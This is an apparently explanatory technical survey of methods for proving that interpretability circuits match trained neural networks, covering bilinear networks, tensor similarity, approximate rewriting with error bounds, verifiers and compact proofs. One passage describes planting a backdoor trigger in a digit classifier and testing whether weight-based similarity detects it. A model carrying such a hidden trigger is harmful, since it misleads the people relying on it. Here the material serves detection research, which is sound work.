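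Random sampling can test whether two deep polynomial networks are exactly equal with less computation. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if two different polynomials have degree at most n and each input is drawn at random from N values, they agree with probability at most n/N. Three bilinear layers give a degree of at most 8, so with a million values this probability is at most 8 in a million per test. The test needs exact arithmetic and leaves a small chance of error, but that chance has a known bound, which random sampling lacks for ordinary networks.

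### Simplifying a deep stack

Dooms and colleagues use the same algebra to make a network smaller in three steps. First, they rewrite each layer's tensor so that its rows are perpendicular and have length 1, and push the leftover factor into the next layer. Second, they find the directions in each connection between layers that matter most to the output of the whole network. Neither step changes the function. Third, they delete the least important directions, which does change the function, but they can limit the relative error of the full tensor to an ε chosen in advance.

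They tried it on a three-layer network that recognises digits in street photographs (the SVHN dataset) with about 85% accuracy. Deleting about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and deleting 90% reduced it a little. They also measured how many directions each of the four connections effectively uses. The number seemed to be between 83 and 229 when judged one layer at a time, but was between 2 and 13 when judged by the connections' effect on the whole network. The first two layers were nearly linear, with about 90% of their weight on products with the constant 1.

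The bound applies to the error in the tensor, which an input can amplify. If the input, including its constant 1, has length r, the output of a three-layer network can be off by r⁸ times that error. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) generalise such simplifications as "compressive refinement" in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*.

### Experiments with tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether the score detects a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They trained a network with one bilinear layer on SVHN, then continued training after stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the images and labelling those images "9". The backdoor worked on 96% of stamped images, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%.

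They then compared checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from before and after the attack. The separation is the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the attack minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides:

| What they compared | Separation |
| --- | --- |
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
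| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity separates the two groups without any data, whereas outputs reveal the backdoor clearly only to someone who already has the trigger. Its advantage is modest over comparing weights directly, which the team calls "not a bad baseline" in its post. The team also writes that picking out the "9" in advance would be cheating, but expects that tracing the change through the weights would point mostly to that digit. Tensor similarity also needs a clean earlier checkpoint for comparison, which a user who suspects a backdoor may not have.

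In a second experiment, one bilinear layer learned to add numbers modulo 113. It fitted its training examples almost at once but got unseen sums right only much later. The similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks, corresponding to the untrained network, the memorising network and the final one. They also showed that the network kept reorganising after it reached perfect accuracy, as it settled on its Fourier frequencies.

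The largest model tested was a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLP layers and 2.9 million parameters, trained on about 4 billion tokens. Over 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several distinct phases with sharp transitions, while the other measures only distinguished the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The team did not investigate what had changed between phases. A commenter on their post objected that much of the measured difference in a language model could come from random strings that nobody would type. A team member replied that they wanted those differences to count, and that a different M could focus the score on a chosen dataset.

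How well tensor similarity predicts behaviour depends on the inputs. In a toy task with nine input distributions, its correlation with output similarity was above 0.9 for eight of them and 0.61 for the ninth, in which one input was always −10.

These experiments compare trained networks with one another, mostly checkpoints from a single run. None of them tests a circuit claim, which would require comparing a component with a simpler circuit that a researcher proposed for it.

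### A score near 1

A researcher with a proposed circuit will probably get a score like 0.999, and it is hard to say what that establishes. Suppose a component computes the sum of the squares of its 10,000 inputs, and the circuit does the same but ignores the last input. Under the Gaussian metric, their similarity is about 1 − 10^−8, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. Yet when only the last input is non-zero, the component outputs its square and the circuit outputs 0, and a backdoor could cause the same kind of mismatch.

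A score near 1 describes average behaviour on Gaussian inputs, or the distance between two tensors, so it neither proves equality nor bounds the worst error. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that their method turns verifying faithfulness into "a solved algebraic problem". This is true for exact equality between single layers, if the arithmetic is exact. For the approximate circuits that researchers usually propose, the score is a measurement rather than a proof, although it is in some ways a better measurement than sampled outputs.

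### How well these networks perform

All of this matters more if people have reason to train such networks. On SVHN, Dooms and colleagues found χ-nets slightly less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth they tried:

| Number of layers | Accuracy of χ-net | Accuracy of ReLU network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

Pearce and colleagues found that transformers with bilinear MLP layers use training data about 6% less efficiently. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) provides the best evidence on replacing attention as well. Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters until they reached the same loss. Bilinear MLP layers did about as well as SwiGLU layers, a standard design used in models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. A SwiGLU layer is nearly bilinear,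 since it computes D(swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx), where swish is a smooth curve similar to ReLU. The model that replaced both the MLP layers and attention needed about 4% more data.

Riggs estimates that bilinear attention performs somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. The bilinear version had about 10% more parameters, and the comparison treated both kinds of attention as equally fast per step, although softmax ran faster because its code was optimised. At the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear models did much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for softmax. Bilinear attention is also less expressive, because the size of a head limits how complex its attention pattern can be, however long the text is.

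The models were not pure polynomials either. Riggs says in the comments that they normalise the vectors used to compute attention scores, a step that does not fit into a tensor network. The performance results and the exact algebra therefore apply to slightly different models. Nobody has reported a purely polynomial language model at the scale of current commercial ones.

Converting existing models might be easier than training new ones. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) report in *Weight-Based Decomposition* that further training can turn TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, into a version with bilinear layers. But a proof about the converted model would not apply to the original, because the extra training changes the function the model computes.

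## Can rewriting handle a circuit that matches only approximately?

Yes, but each step of the proof needs an explicit bound on its error, and the proof also needs a bound on how much the rest of the network can magnify that error. Mathematicians have worked out rules for this kind of reasoning, and the arithmetic is easy for a short chain, but over many layers the error bound can grow too large to be useful.

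Exact equality is rare in trained networks because ordinary training doesn't optimize for it. A 32-bit floating-point number can take about eight million values between 1 and 2, and a rewrite rule may apply to only one of them.

A proof that uses ≈ instead of = has to give an error bound for each step and add the bounds up. Otherwise, a hundred steps of the form 0 ≈ 0.01, 0.01 ≈ 0.02 and so on would prove that 0 ≈ 1. The error from applying an approximate rule inside a larger diagram also depends on what comes after it, whereas an exact rule holds inside any diagram.

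### How an error passes through the next stage

Suppose a network applies f and then g, and a simplified version applies f′ and then g′. Let f′ be within ε₁ of f and g′ within ε₂ of g. Let g stretch distances by at most K, so that |g(u) − g(v)| ≤ K|u − v|. (Mathematicians call K a Lipschitz constant.) To compare the two versions, go through a mixed one that applies f′ and then g:

|g(f(x)) − g′(f′(x))| ≤ |g(f(x)) − g(f′(x))| + |g(f′(x)) − g′(f′(x))| ≤ Kε₁ + ε₂.

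In the first term, g acts on two inputs that are at most ε₁ apart. In the second, g and g′ act on the same input.

If the second weight in the two-neuron component from Section 1 is 0.9 instead of 1, the component computes ρ(x) − 0.9ρ(−x), which is x when x is positive and 0.9x when x is negative. Its distance from a bare wire is at most 0.1 on [−1, 1] but unbounded on the whole real line. If the next stage multiplies by 3, then K = 3 and the maximum error grows to 0.3. If we also replace that stage with multiplication by 3.05, which differs from it by at most 0.05 on [−1, 1], the total error is at most 0.35.

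At x = −1 the error is exactly that large, because the original gives 3 × (−0.9) = −2.7 and the simplified version gives −3.05. If we had replaced 3 with 2.95 instead, the error at x = −1 would have been only 0.25, because the two errors partly cancel. The bound doesn't reflect this cancellation because it doesn't account for the signs of the errors.

In the example, the original component outputs values between −0.9 and 1, but the wire that replaces it carries values down to −1, so the replacement for the second stage has to be accurate on this larger range. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) tracks this range in a proof that replaces each gate of a computation with a small network. At every layer, the proof updates one number for the error so far and another for the size of the region where the next replacement has to be accurate.

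### Mixing approximate and exact steps

An exact step adds no error, so a proof can make one small approximation and use exact rules for everything else. Section 1 ended with a pair of neurons that the two-neuron rule could not remove, because one of them was h₂ = ρ(−a + 1.99b) and the rule requires ρ(−a + 2b).

Suppose b lies between −1 and 1, and change 1.99 to 2. The input to ρ moves by at most 0.01. ReLU has K = 1, and h₂ then enters the output y with a weight of −1 and passes through one more ReLU, so y also moves by at most 0.01. From here the exact proof in Section 1 applies as it stands. It follows that

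y = ρ(a − 2b + 3ρ(b) − 1), to within 0.01.

At a = 0 and b = 1 the original network outputs 0.01 and the circuit outputs 0, so the bound cannot be improved.

*Neural Network Approximation and Structural Complexity of Semilinear PDEs with Lower Bounds* (2026) similarly combines exact rewriting with error tracking, for networks that approximate solutions of differential equations. It joins networks end to end by applying the two-neuron rule in reverse, which is exact, and then tracks the approximation errors through the resulting graph. Tracking the errors requires a Lipschitz constant and a range of inputs and outputs for every node.

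### Many layers

If a network has L stages with the same K, and each replacement is within ε, the total error is at most

ε(1 + K + K² + … + K^(L−1)).

For 12 stages and ε = 0.01 this gives:

| K | Bound on the total error |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 41 |
| 3 | 2,657 |

Later stages can multiply an error in the first stage by K^11, but no later stage multiplies an error in the last one. A claim about a component near the end of a network is therefore much easier to extend to the whole network than one about a component near the start.

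Transformers have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so a layer computes x + h(x). An existing error passes through the addition unchanged, and h can add up to k times as much, where k is the Lipschitz constant of h. The layer therefore has K ≤ 1 + k. With k = 0.1, the 12-layer bound is 0.21. Without the residual connections, each layer would shrink existing errors tenfold, and the bound would be about 0.011. When k is small, though, the residual connection limits the effect of each replacement. Multiplying out (1 + k)^11 gives one term for each of the 2,048 routes by which an error in the first layer can pass through or around the 11 later ones, like the paths in Section 4.

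Attention is harder to bound because it multiplies values by each other. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) attaches two numbers to every value, a limit on its size and a limit on its error. If two values have sizes up to A and B and errors up to α and β, the rules are as follows, leaving out the extra terms that the paper includes for rounding:

| Operation | Size of result | Error of result |
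| --- | --- | --- |
| Add | A + B | α + β |
| Multiply | AB | Aβ + Bα + αβ |
| Apply ρ to the first value | A | α |

Multiplying two values of size 10, each with an error of up to 0.1, gives an error of up to 2.01. A stage that multiplies its inputs therefore has no single K that works for all inputs, because K depends on the range of the inputs.

Bounds of this kind can be far larger than the true error. For example, the pair ρ(x) − ρ(−x) exactly equals a wire, so an error of δ in x produces an error of δ in the output. But each neuron passes on an error of up to δ, so the addition rule gives a bound of 2δ. After ten such pairs in a row, the bound is 1,024δ, while the true error is still δ. Using exact rewriting to replace each pair with a wire before calculating the bound removes this excess.

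### Equations that carry a tolerance

Logicians have turned this bookkeeping into formal proof systems. Mardare, Panangaden and Plotkin introduced one in 2016 and developed it further in *On the Axiomatizability of Quantitative Algebras* (2018). Its equations have the form s =_ε t, which means that s and t are at most ε apart. Ordinary equality is the case ε = 0. The main change is to the rule for chaining equations: from s =_ε t and t =_ε′ u, we can conclude only s =_(ε+ε′) u.

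Their system also requires every operation to be non-expansive, meaning that if each input changes by at most ε, the output changes by at most ε. K can therefore be at most 1. ReLU satisfies this condition, but multiplication by 3 and even addition do not. Changing 0 + 0 to 0.1 + 0.1 moves each input by 0.1 but the result by 0.2. The system suits operations like averaging, and its standard examples are distances between probability distributions.

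Lobbia, Różowski and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra*, extend the idea to string diagrams. Their basic rule for sequential composition is

if f =_ε f′ and g =_ε′ g′, then f ; g =_(ε+ε′) f′ ; g′.

They prove that if an approximate equation holds in every model of a set of axioms, the rules can derive it. They also give a complete set of axioms for the total variation distance between random processes, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two processes assign to the same event.

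The errors really do have to add up in that case. Suppose one process always outputs 0 and its replacement outputs a fair coin toss, a distance of 1/2. A second process keeps 0 and turns 1 into a coin toss, while its replacement turns 0 into a coin toss and keeps 1, again a distance of 1/2. The original chain always outputs 0, and the replacement does so only a quarter of the time, so they are 3/4 apart. (Lobbia and colleagues also report 3/4 for their own example, but the matrices they print give 1/4. Their conclusion is still correct.)

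The sequential rule is unsound for ordinary distances between real numbers. When the 0.9 component is followed by multiplication by 3, the rule gives an error of 0.1, but the true error is 0.3. One repair is to measure distance in different units on different wires, so that a distance of 0.3 on the wire after the ×3 box counts as 0.1. Lobbia and colleagues leave open how diagrams should represent distances on their inputs and outputs, and they leave machine learning to future work.

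*Beyond Nonexpansive Operations in Quantitative Algebraic Reasoning* (Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli, 2022) gives another approach, for formulas instead of diagrams. Each operation has its own way of measuring the distance between lists of inputs. Addition, for example, satisfies the rule if the distance between (x, y) and (x′, y′) is |x − x′| + |y − y′|.

### The quantum version and why it does not transfer directly

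*Picture-perfect Quantum Key Distribution* (Kissinger, Tull and Westerbaan, 2017) uses a version of approximate rewriting for quantum theory that allows processes to magnify errors. The norm ‖f‖ measures how much a process f can enlarge its input, and norms satisfy ‖g ∘ f‖ ≤ ‖g‖‖f‖, where g ∘ f means f followed by g. If two small diagrams differ by at most ε, then putting each into the same larger diagram gives results that differ by at most ε times the product of the norms of the other boxes.

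Kissinger and colleagues used this to strengthen a proof about secret keys. The exact proof uses diagrams to show that an eavesdropper who causes no disturbance learns nothing. They replaced each equation in that proof with an approximate one. The resulting proof shows that if the disturbance is at most ε, the eavesdropper's process is within N√ε of one that extracts no information, where N depends only on the size of the system the two parties share.

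Quantum gates preserve length, so each has norm 1 and the total error is at most the sum of the individual errors. This bound could fill a gap in the rounding method from Section 2. If a checker rounded 10,000 phases by at most 10^−12 each before simplifying, the total error in the quantum circuit's matrix would be at most 10^−8.

In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) propose explaining an AI model's outputs by rewriting diagrams whose parts people can interpret. They allow approximate equations, provided that the approximation is quantified and carries over to larger diagrams, and suggest norms as one natural way to do this.

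For neurons, however, limiting the size of the output relative to the input does not limit how much differences between inputs are stretched. Let g(x) = σ(100x − 99), where σ clips its input to the range from 0 to 1. The output of g is never larger in size than its input, so its norm in this sense is 1. Now replace a wire before g with multiplication by 0.99. This changes the input to g by only 1%, but at x = 1 the output drops from 1 to 0. The norm rule works for linear maps because a linear g satisfies g(u) − g(v) = g(u − v). For a network, one has to use K instead, which is 100 for the g in this example.

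Tull and colleagues illustrate their idea with toy examples and say its practical use has yet to be demonstrated. In one example, a language model treats employed homeowners as "reliable" and grants loans to applicants described as "reliable". It may still refuse loans to employed homeowners, because a black-box model's behaviour on these different inputs need not be connected.

### Do faithful parts make a faithful whole?

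Gauderis and colleagues, whose interpretability framework also uses string diagrams, call an explanation compositionally faithful if one can reconstruct every component from it to within a tolerance ε. They write that reconstructing the components "necessarily recovers global behaviour upon composition". This is true when ε = 0, for the reason given in Section 1.

Rewriting can fail badly when the tolerance is positive. For example, a chain of 12 stages that each multiply by 3 outputs 0 when its input is 0. If each stage is replaced with 3x + 0.01, which is within 0.01 of the original stage for every input, the new chain outputs about 2,657 for the same input.

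Read literally, the paper's formal definition avoids the counterexample, because it applies the tolerance to every diagram built from the components, including the whole network. This therefore assumes the faithfulness of the whole instead of deriving it from the components. The appendix does distinguish methods that match each component from methods that match only the complete network. With a tolerance, neither kind of match implies the other, since errors in the components can also cancel. Matching the components would imply matching the whole network only if the definition also limited K for each component.

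### Average error over data

Researchers mostly measure average error on sample inputs, and Gauderis and colleagues also allow this. The average limits how many inputs can have large errors. If the mean error is 0.01, at most 1% of the inputs can have an error of 1 or more. This limit holds only for inputs from the same distribution, and replacing a component changes the distribution that the next component receives.

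Suppose f outputs only whole numbers on the data, and f′ is always too high by 0.01. Let g be a wire, which returns its input unchanged, and let g′ agree with g on whole numbers but be 100 too high at points 0.01 above them. When each is tested separately on the original network's values, f′ has an average error of 0.01 and g′ has none. But applying g′ to the output of f′ gives a result that is off by about 100. The worst-case bound avoids this problem because it requires g′ to be accurate on everything that f′ can output.

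Average errors can still be combined if one knows how much the *replacement* stretches distances. Call this K′ and compare the two versions through g′(f(x)) instead of g(f′(x)):

mean |g(f(x)) − g′(f′(x))| ≤ ε₂ + K′ε₁.

Both errors are now averages over values from the original network, which are easy to collect. In the example, K′ is at least 10,000, so the bound correctly allows an error of 100. This version may suit interpretability because the replacement is a small, readable circuit, and its K′ should be easier to calculate than the K of a trained component. The result still holds only on average over the chosen data.

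### Has anyone tried it on a trained network?

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply approximate diagram rewriting to a trained network. Recent work on approximate diagrams concerns other subjects. *Parametric Iteration in Resource Theories* (Di Giorgio, Sobocinski and Voorneveld, 2025) uses diagrams to prove that the chance of guessing a random key tends to zero as the key gets longer. *A Diagrammatic Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Nondeterministic Processes* (Różowski, Piedeleu and colleagues, 2026) gives sound and complete rules for the distance between machines that can choose between several next steps. Two machines are 2^−n apart if their behaviour matches for n steps and no further, so a difference counts for less the later it appears. In a deep network, an early error can instead grow at every layer.

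The closest work on neural networks is *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026), which studies Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. These networks learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. The method replaces every curve with straight segments and proves a worst-case bound on the whole network's error. The bound is a weighted sum of the errors of the individual curves, so curves with larger weights in this sum need more accurate replacements. But the simplified network keeps the original connections, whereas a circuit claim is usually that a component can be replaced by something with fewer parts and different connections.

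## How do other methods prove that a circuit matches a network?

Researchers have used three methods other than diagram rewriting to prove things about trained networks. A verifier can compare a network with a circuit over a whole region of inputs. Differential verification does this with tighter bounds when the network and circuit have similar weights. A compact proof uses a researcher's interpretation of a network to shorten a proof of its accuracy. All three have been limited to small networks, but they have achieved more than rewriting has.

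### How a verifier bounds a network

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region. Most use bound propagation. They start from the range of the inputs and work out, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can take.

Linear layers are easy to bound, but ReLU is harder because its graph bends at zero. If a neuron's input t lies between −3 and 3, a verifier can bound its output ρ(t) between the parallel lines t/2 and t/2 + 1.5. The true output always lies between these lines, so the conclusions are sound, but the lines also allow values that the neuron can't output for a given t, which makes the resulting bounds looser.

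The two-neuron component from Section 1, ρ(t) − ρ(−t), shows how loose the bounds can be. The component equals t exactly, but the band for ρ(−t) runs from −t/2 to −t/2 + 1.5, so subtracting it from the band for ρ(t) proves only that the component is within 1.5 of t. To tighten the bound, the verifier splits the problem into t ≥ 0 and t ≤ 0. In each case both neurons are straight lines and the bound becomes exact. The proof by hand uses the same two cases, but a verifier has to find them again for every such pair, and the number of cases can double with each neuron it splits.

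### Verifying a network and a circuit together

Verifiers work on a single network, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one, which they call a siamese encoding. To test the input robustness defined in Section 1, they feed the same input to the network and to a copy of the circuit. The verifier α,β-CROWN then searches the region for an input that makes the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ. If it proves that none exists, the circuit is certified.

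Patching robustness uses two inputs. The circuit receives a fixed image x, and the full network receives an image z that can vary over the region. Nodes outside the circuit take the values they have when the full network runs on z. The verifier checks that the tolerance holds for every z in the region.

To find a small circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and go through its parts from the last layer to the first. They delete a part if the smaller circuit still passes the test. One version of this search tests only the sample images, and the other asks the verifier about every image in the region. These are the results for input robustness, with average circuit sizes:

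| Images | Parts in network | Radius | Tolerance δ | Size, sampling | Size, certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 6.8 |

The radius is the most that any pixel may change. On every dataset, most of the sampled circuits failed certification (Section 1). The certified circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but each took from 3 minutes for TaxiNet to 50 minutes for CIFAR-10 to find, compared with less than a second for sampling.

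Each certificate covers only three test images of the same class and tiny changes to them. In the three classification tasks, it also covers only the score of the correct class. A tolerance of 2.0 is generous, because a change of 2 in one score changes the odds of that class by a factor of about 7 if the other scores stay the same.

Larger regions need larger circuits. On MNIST, the certified circuits grew from 14.5 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 28.8 at a radius of 0.05, which is most of the network. None of the sampled circuits passed at the larger radius. Some of the growth may come from the verifier's limit of 45 seconds per query, because the search can't safely delete a neuron if the verifier runs out of time.

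The patching-robust circuits for CIFAR-10 kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they simplify the network very little, and each took 90 minutes to compute. The circuits kept an average of 17.0 neurons on MNIST, 34.3 filters on GTSRB and 5.4 filters on TaxiNet.

The failure rate also depends on how strict the test is. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues tried a weaker condition, which required only that the correct class keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Sampled circuits then passed 73% of the time instead of 19%.

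### When is a circuit minimal?

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", which their six-node example from Section 1 illustrates. Its nodes are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and v₆ = 0, where ⊕ is exclusive or. The whole network computes x₂.

| Type of minimality | Condition on a circuit that works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | deleting at least one of its parts breaks it | v₁, v₆ |
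| Locally minimal | deleting any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | deleting any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

(For the first row, Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅, but that circuit is locally minimal as well.)

In this example, the greedy search can delete v₆, which is always 0. It then stops with five nodes because deleting any one of them changes the output, even though v₁ alone would be enough. A rewriting system with the law x ⊕ x = 0 would cancel v₂ against v₃ and v₄ against v₅, leaving v₁. Rewriting can also produce a circuit that is not a subgraph of the network, whereas this search only deletes parts.

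For n parts, one pass of the greedy search needs n checks. Repeating passes until nothing changes guarantees local minimality but can take about n² checks. A binary search needs about log n checks but guarantees only quasi-minimality.

A single greedy pass reaches a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic when it requires both input and patching robustness, under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and any combination of values that the parts can take separately must also be possible for a single input. The second condition is strict. For example, the neurons ρ(x) and ρ(−x) violate it because each can output 1, but never both for the same x.

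A monotonic test also makes it possible to bound the size of the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of parts whose deletion from the full network breaks the agreement. Every working circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set, so the smallest selection that does this is a smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three parts on MNIST, which gives a lower bound on the circuit's size. Some of the greedy circuits met this bound, so they were as small as possible under a monotonic test.

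### Differential verification

The siamese encoding does not use the similarity between the two halves. Suppose both halves contain the same neuron ρ(t), with t between −3 and 3. If the verifier encloses each copy in its own band, the bands allow the copies to differ by as much as 1.5, although they are identical.

*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) avoids this by pairing each neuron of one network with a neuron of the other and bounding the difference between them directly, layer by layer. If the networks are identical, the bound is 0 at every layer.

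Two facts are enough to carry the difference through a ReLU network. Let x and x′ be the values of paired neurons, and w and w′ the weights on their outgoing connections. Then

wx − w′x′ = w(x − x′) + (w − w′)x′.

The first term scales the difference accumulated so far, and the second adds the effect of the different weights. For ReLU, the new difference ρ(x) − ρ(x′) always lies between 0 and x − x′.

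For example, when a and b lie between −1 and 1, ρ(−a + 2b) ranges from 0 to 3 and ρ(−a + 1.99b) ranges from 0 to 2.99. Bounding each neuron separately therefore allows a difference of 3. The inputs to the two neurons differ by only 0.01b, so the differential method gives a bound of 0.01, the same as the hand calculation in Section 5.

*NeuroDiff* (2020) introduced tighter approximations of the difference between two networks, and was up to 1,000 times faster and 5 times more accurate than the best earlier tool. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeryDiff, a tool that represents each neuron's value as a zonotope, which is a linear function of the inputs plus some bounded error terms. VeryDiff also keeps a zonotope for the difference between the networks.

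They tested it on pairs in which the second network was a pruned version of the first, sometimes with further training. The table gives the number of pairs and input regions for which each tool proved equivalence, and the median speed-up on problems that both tools solved:

| Task | Other tool | VeryDiff | Other tool's proofs | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 15 |
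| Handwritten digits | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 43 |
| Handwritten digits | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |
| Particle jets | α,β-CROWN | 77 | 18 | 325 |

The comparisons with NeuroDiff use a slightly different condition, so the counts differ. Teuber and colleagues warn that the 517-fold speed-up may be exaggerated. On the digits, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62, which matters if many proposed circuits are wrong.

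Differential verification could speed up Hadad and colleagues' search for circuits. A circuit that consists of part of a network is a kind of pruned network, and they use α,β-CROWN on a joint encoding, the approach that VeryDiff beat. The gain would probably be largest at the start of the search, when the circuit is still close to the full network, because Teuber and colleagues found that larger differences in weights can reduce the advantage of differential verification.

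The method is less suited to a circuit that a researcher writes down independently, because both networks must have the same number of layers and their neurons must correspond. Padding a narrow layer with zeros is possible, but pairing a neuron with a zero gives a difference as large as the neuron's value.

Differential bounds also don't help prove that two classifiers always output the same class, and in the experiments they slowed such proofs down. If the first network's top two scores are nearly equal, even a tiny difference between the networks can change the class. Teuber and colleagues therefore consider only inputs on which the first network is confident. A confidence of at least 90% means that the top score leads every other score by at least ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. If the second network changes each of these leads by less than 2.2, it must output the same class. The particle-jet results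 in the table use this kind of condition.

### Proofs that use an interpretation

Verifiers can prove properties of a network without an explanation of how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an explanation makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers' average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs was 99.92%.

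The interpretation is that the head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers it attends to.

A compact proof combines a program that calculates a number from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights are, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The full proof consists of the argument and a record of the program's run on the trained weights, so its length depends mostly on how long the program runs. The program can calculate the exact accuracy by trying every input, but this makes the proof very long. A program that always outputs 0 keeps the proof short, but only shows that the accuracy is at least 0, which is true of any network.

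The useful proofs lie in between:

| Method | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second method relies on the head computing a weighted average. If several smaller numbers take weight from the maximum, the worst case is one of them repeated, so the program only needs to check inputs made of the maximum, the last number and at most one other number. Checking only these inputs and reusing intermediate results cut the work by a factor of about 4 million.

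The third method uses the interpretation more heavily. Numbers well below the maximum receive little attention, so the program assumes the most harmful possibility for what the head copies from each of them instead of working it out. Gross and colleagues compare this with the usual patching experiments, but with the worst possible replacement values.

The averaging trick stops the program from assuming two incompatible worst cases. Suppose it needs the minimum of f(y) + g(y, z), where f(y) = −10y, g(y, z) = 10y + z, and y and z are each 0 or 1. The sum is z, so the minimum is 0. Minimising f and g separately gives −10, because it uses y = 1 for f and y = 0 for g. The trick adds the average of g over z, which is 10y + 0.5, to f and subtracts it from g. The first function is then always 0.5, and the second is z − 0.5, which has a minimum of −0.5, so the total is the correct 0. The trick cancels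 terms exactly before the program takes any bounds, and it doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

### Unexplained noise

The interpretation never fits the weights perfectly. In the table of attention scores, the main pattern, which favours larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so replacing the table with this pattern alone loses little. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better when a network's table was closer to a single pattern.

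The table is a product of several matrices, and multiplying them out takes time. Gross and colleagues tried to save that time by simplifying each matrix separately. They then had to assume that the small errors this introduced combine in the worst possible way, which made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the true error and the guarantee useless. They call this problem compounding structureless noise and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

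This is the same problem as the growing error bounds in Section 5, and here it appears in a single-layer network. It seems to me a more serious obstacle to proofs about large models than the number of inputs.

### Comparing a trained network with an ideal one

A network can give the right answers without using the mechanism a circuit describes, so a guarantee of accuracy does not prove that the circuit matches the network. Two later papers come closer to proving a match by bounding the distance between trained weights and a formula.

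Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one-layer transformers that add numbers a and b modulo 59. For a few frequencies k, such a network gives each possible answer c a score that depends on cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest at the correct answer. Earlier work had treated the MLP layer's part in this as a black box. Yip and colleagues explain it with the identity

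∫ ρ(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron has its own φ and contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under this curve.

The error of this approximation depends on the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve. Since the steepness has a fixed limit, one short calculation covers every a, b and c. For the network they studied most closely, the calculation bounded the relative error at 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency, while the true errors were 0.03 to 0.05. The bound is loose partly because it doesn't account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles. The bound also leaves out the weaker frequencies that each neuron carries, which Yip and colleagues analyse separately.

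Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof has four steps:

1. Use the interpretation to build an idealised network whose weights follow the proposed pattern exactly.
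2. Calculate the margin by which the idealised network prefers the correct answer.
3. Bound how far the trained network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The trained network must be right on all of them.

The second step is fast because of a symmetry. A change of variables shows that the idealised score of an answer z for inputs x and y depends only on x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹, where ⋆ means combining two reorderings. For the correct answer, this expression is always the reordering that changes nothing, so the margin is the same for every input and one run of the network is enough to compute it.

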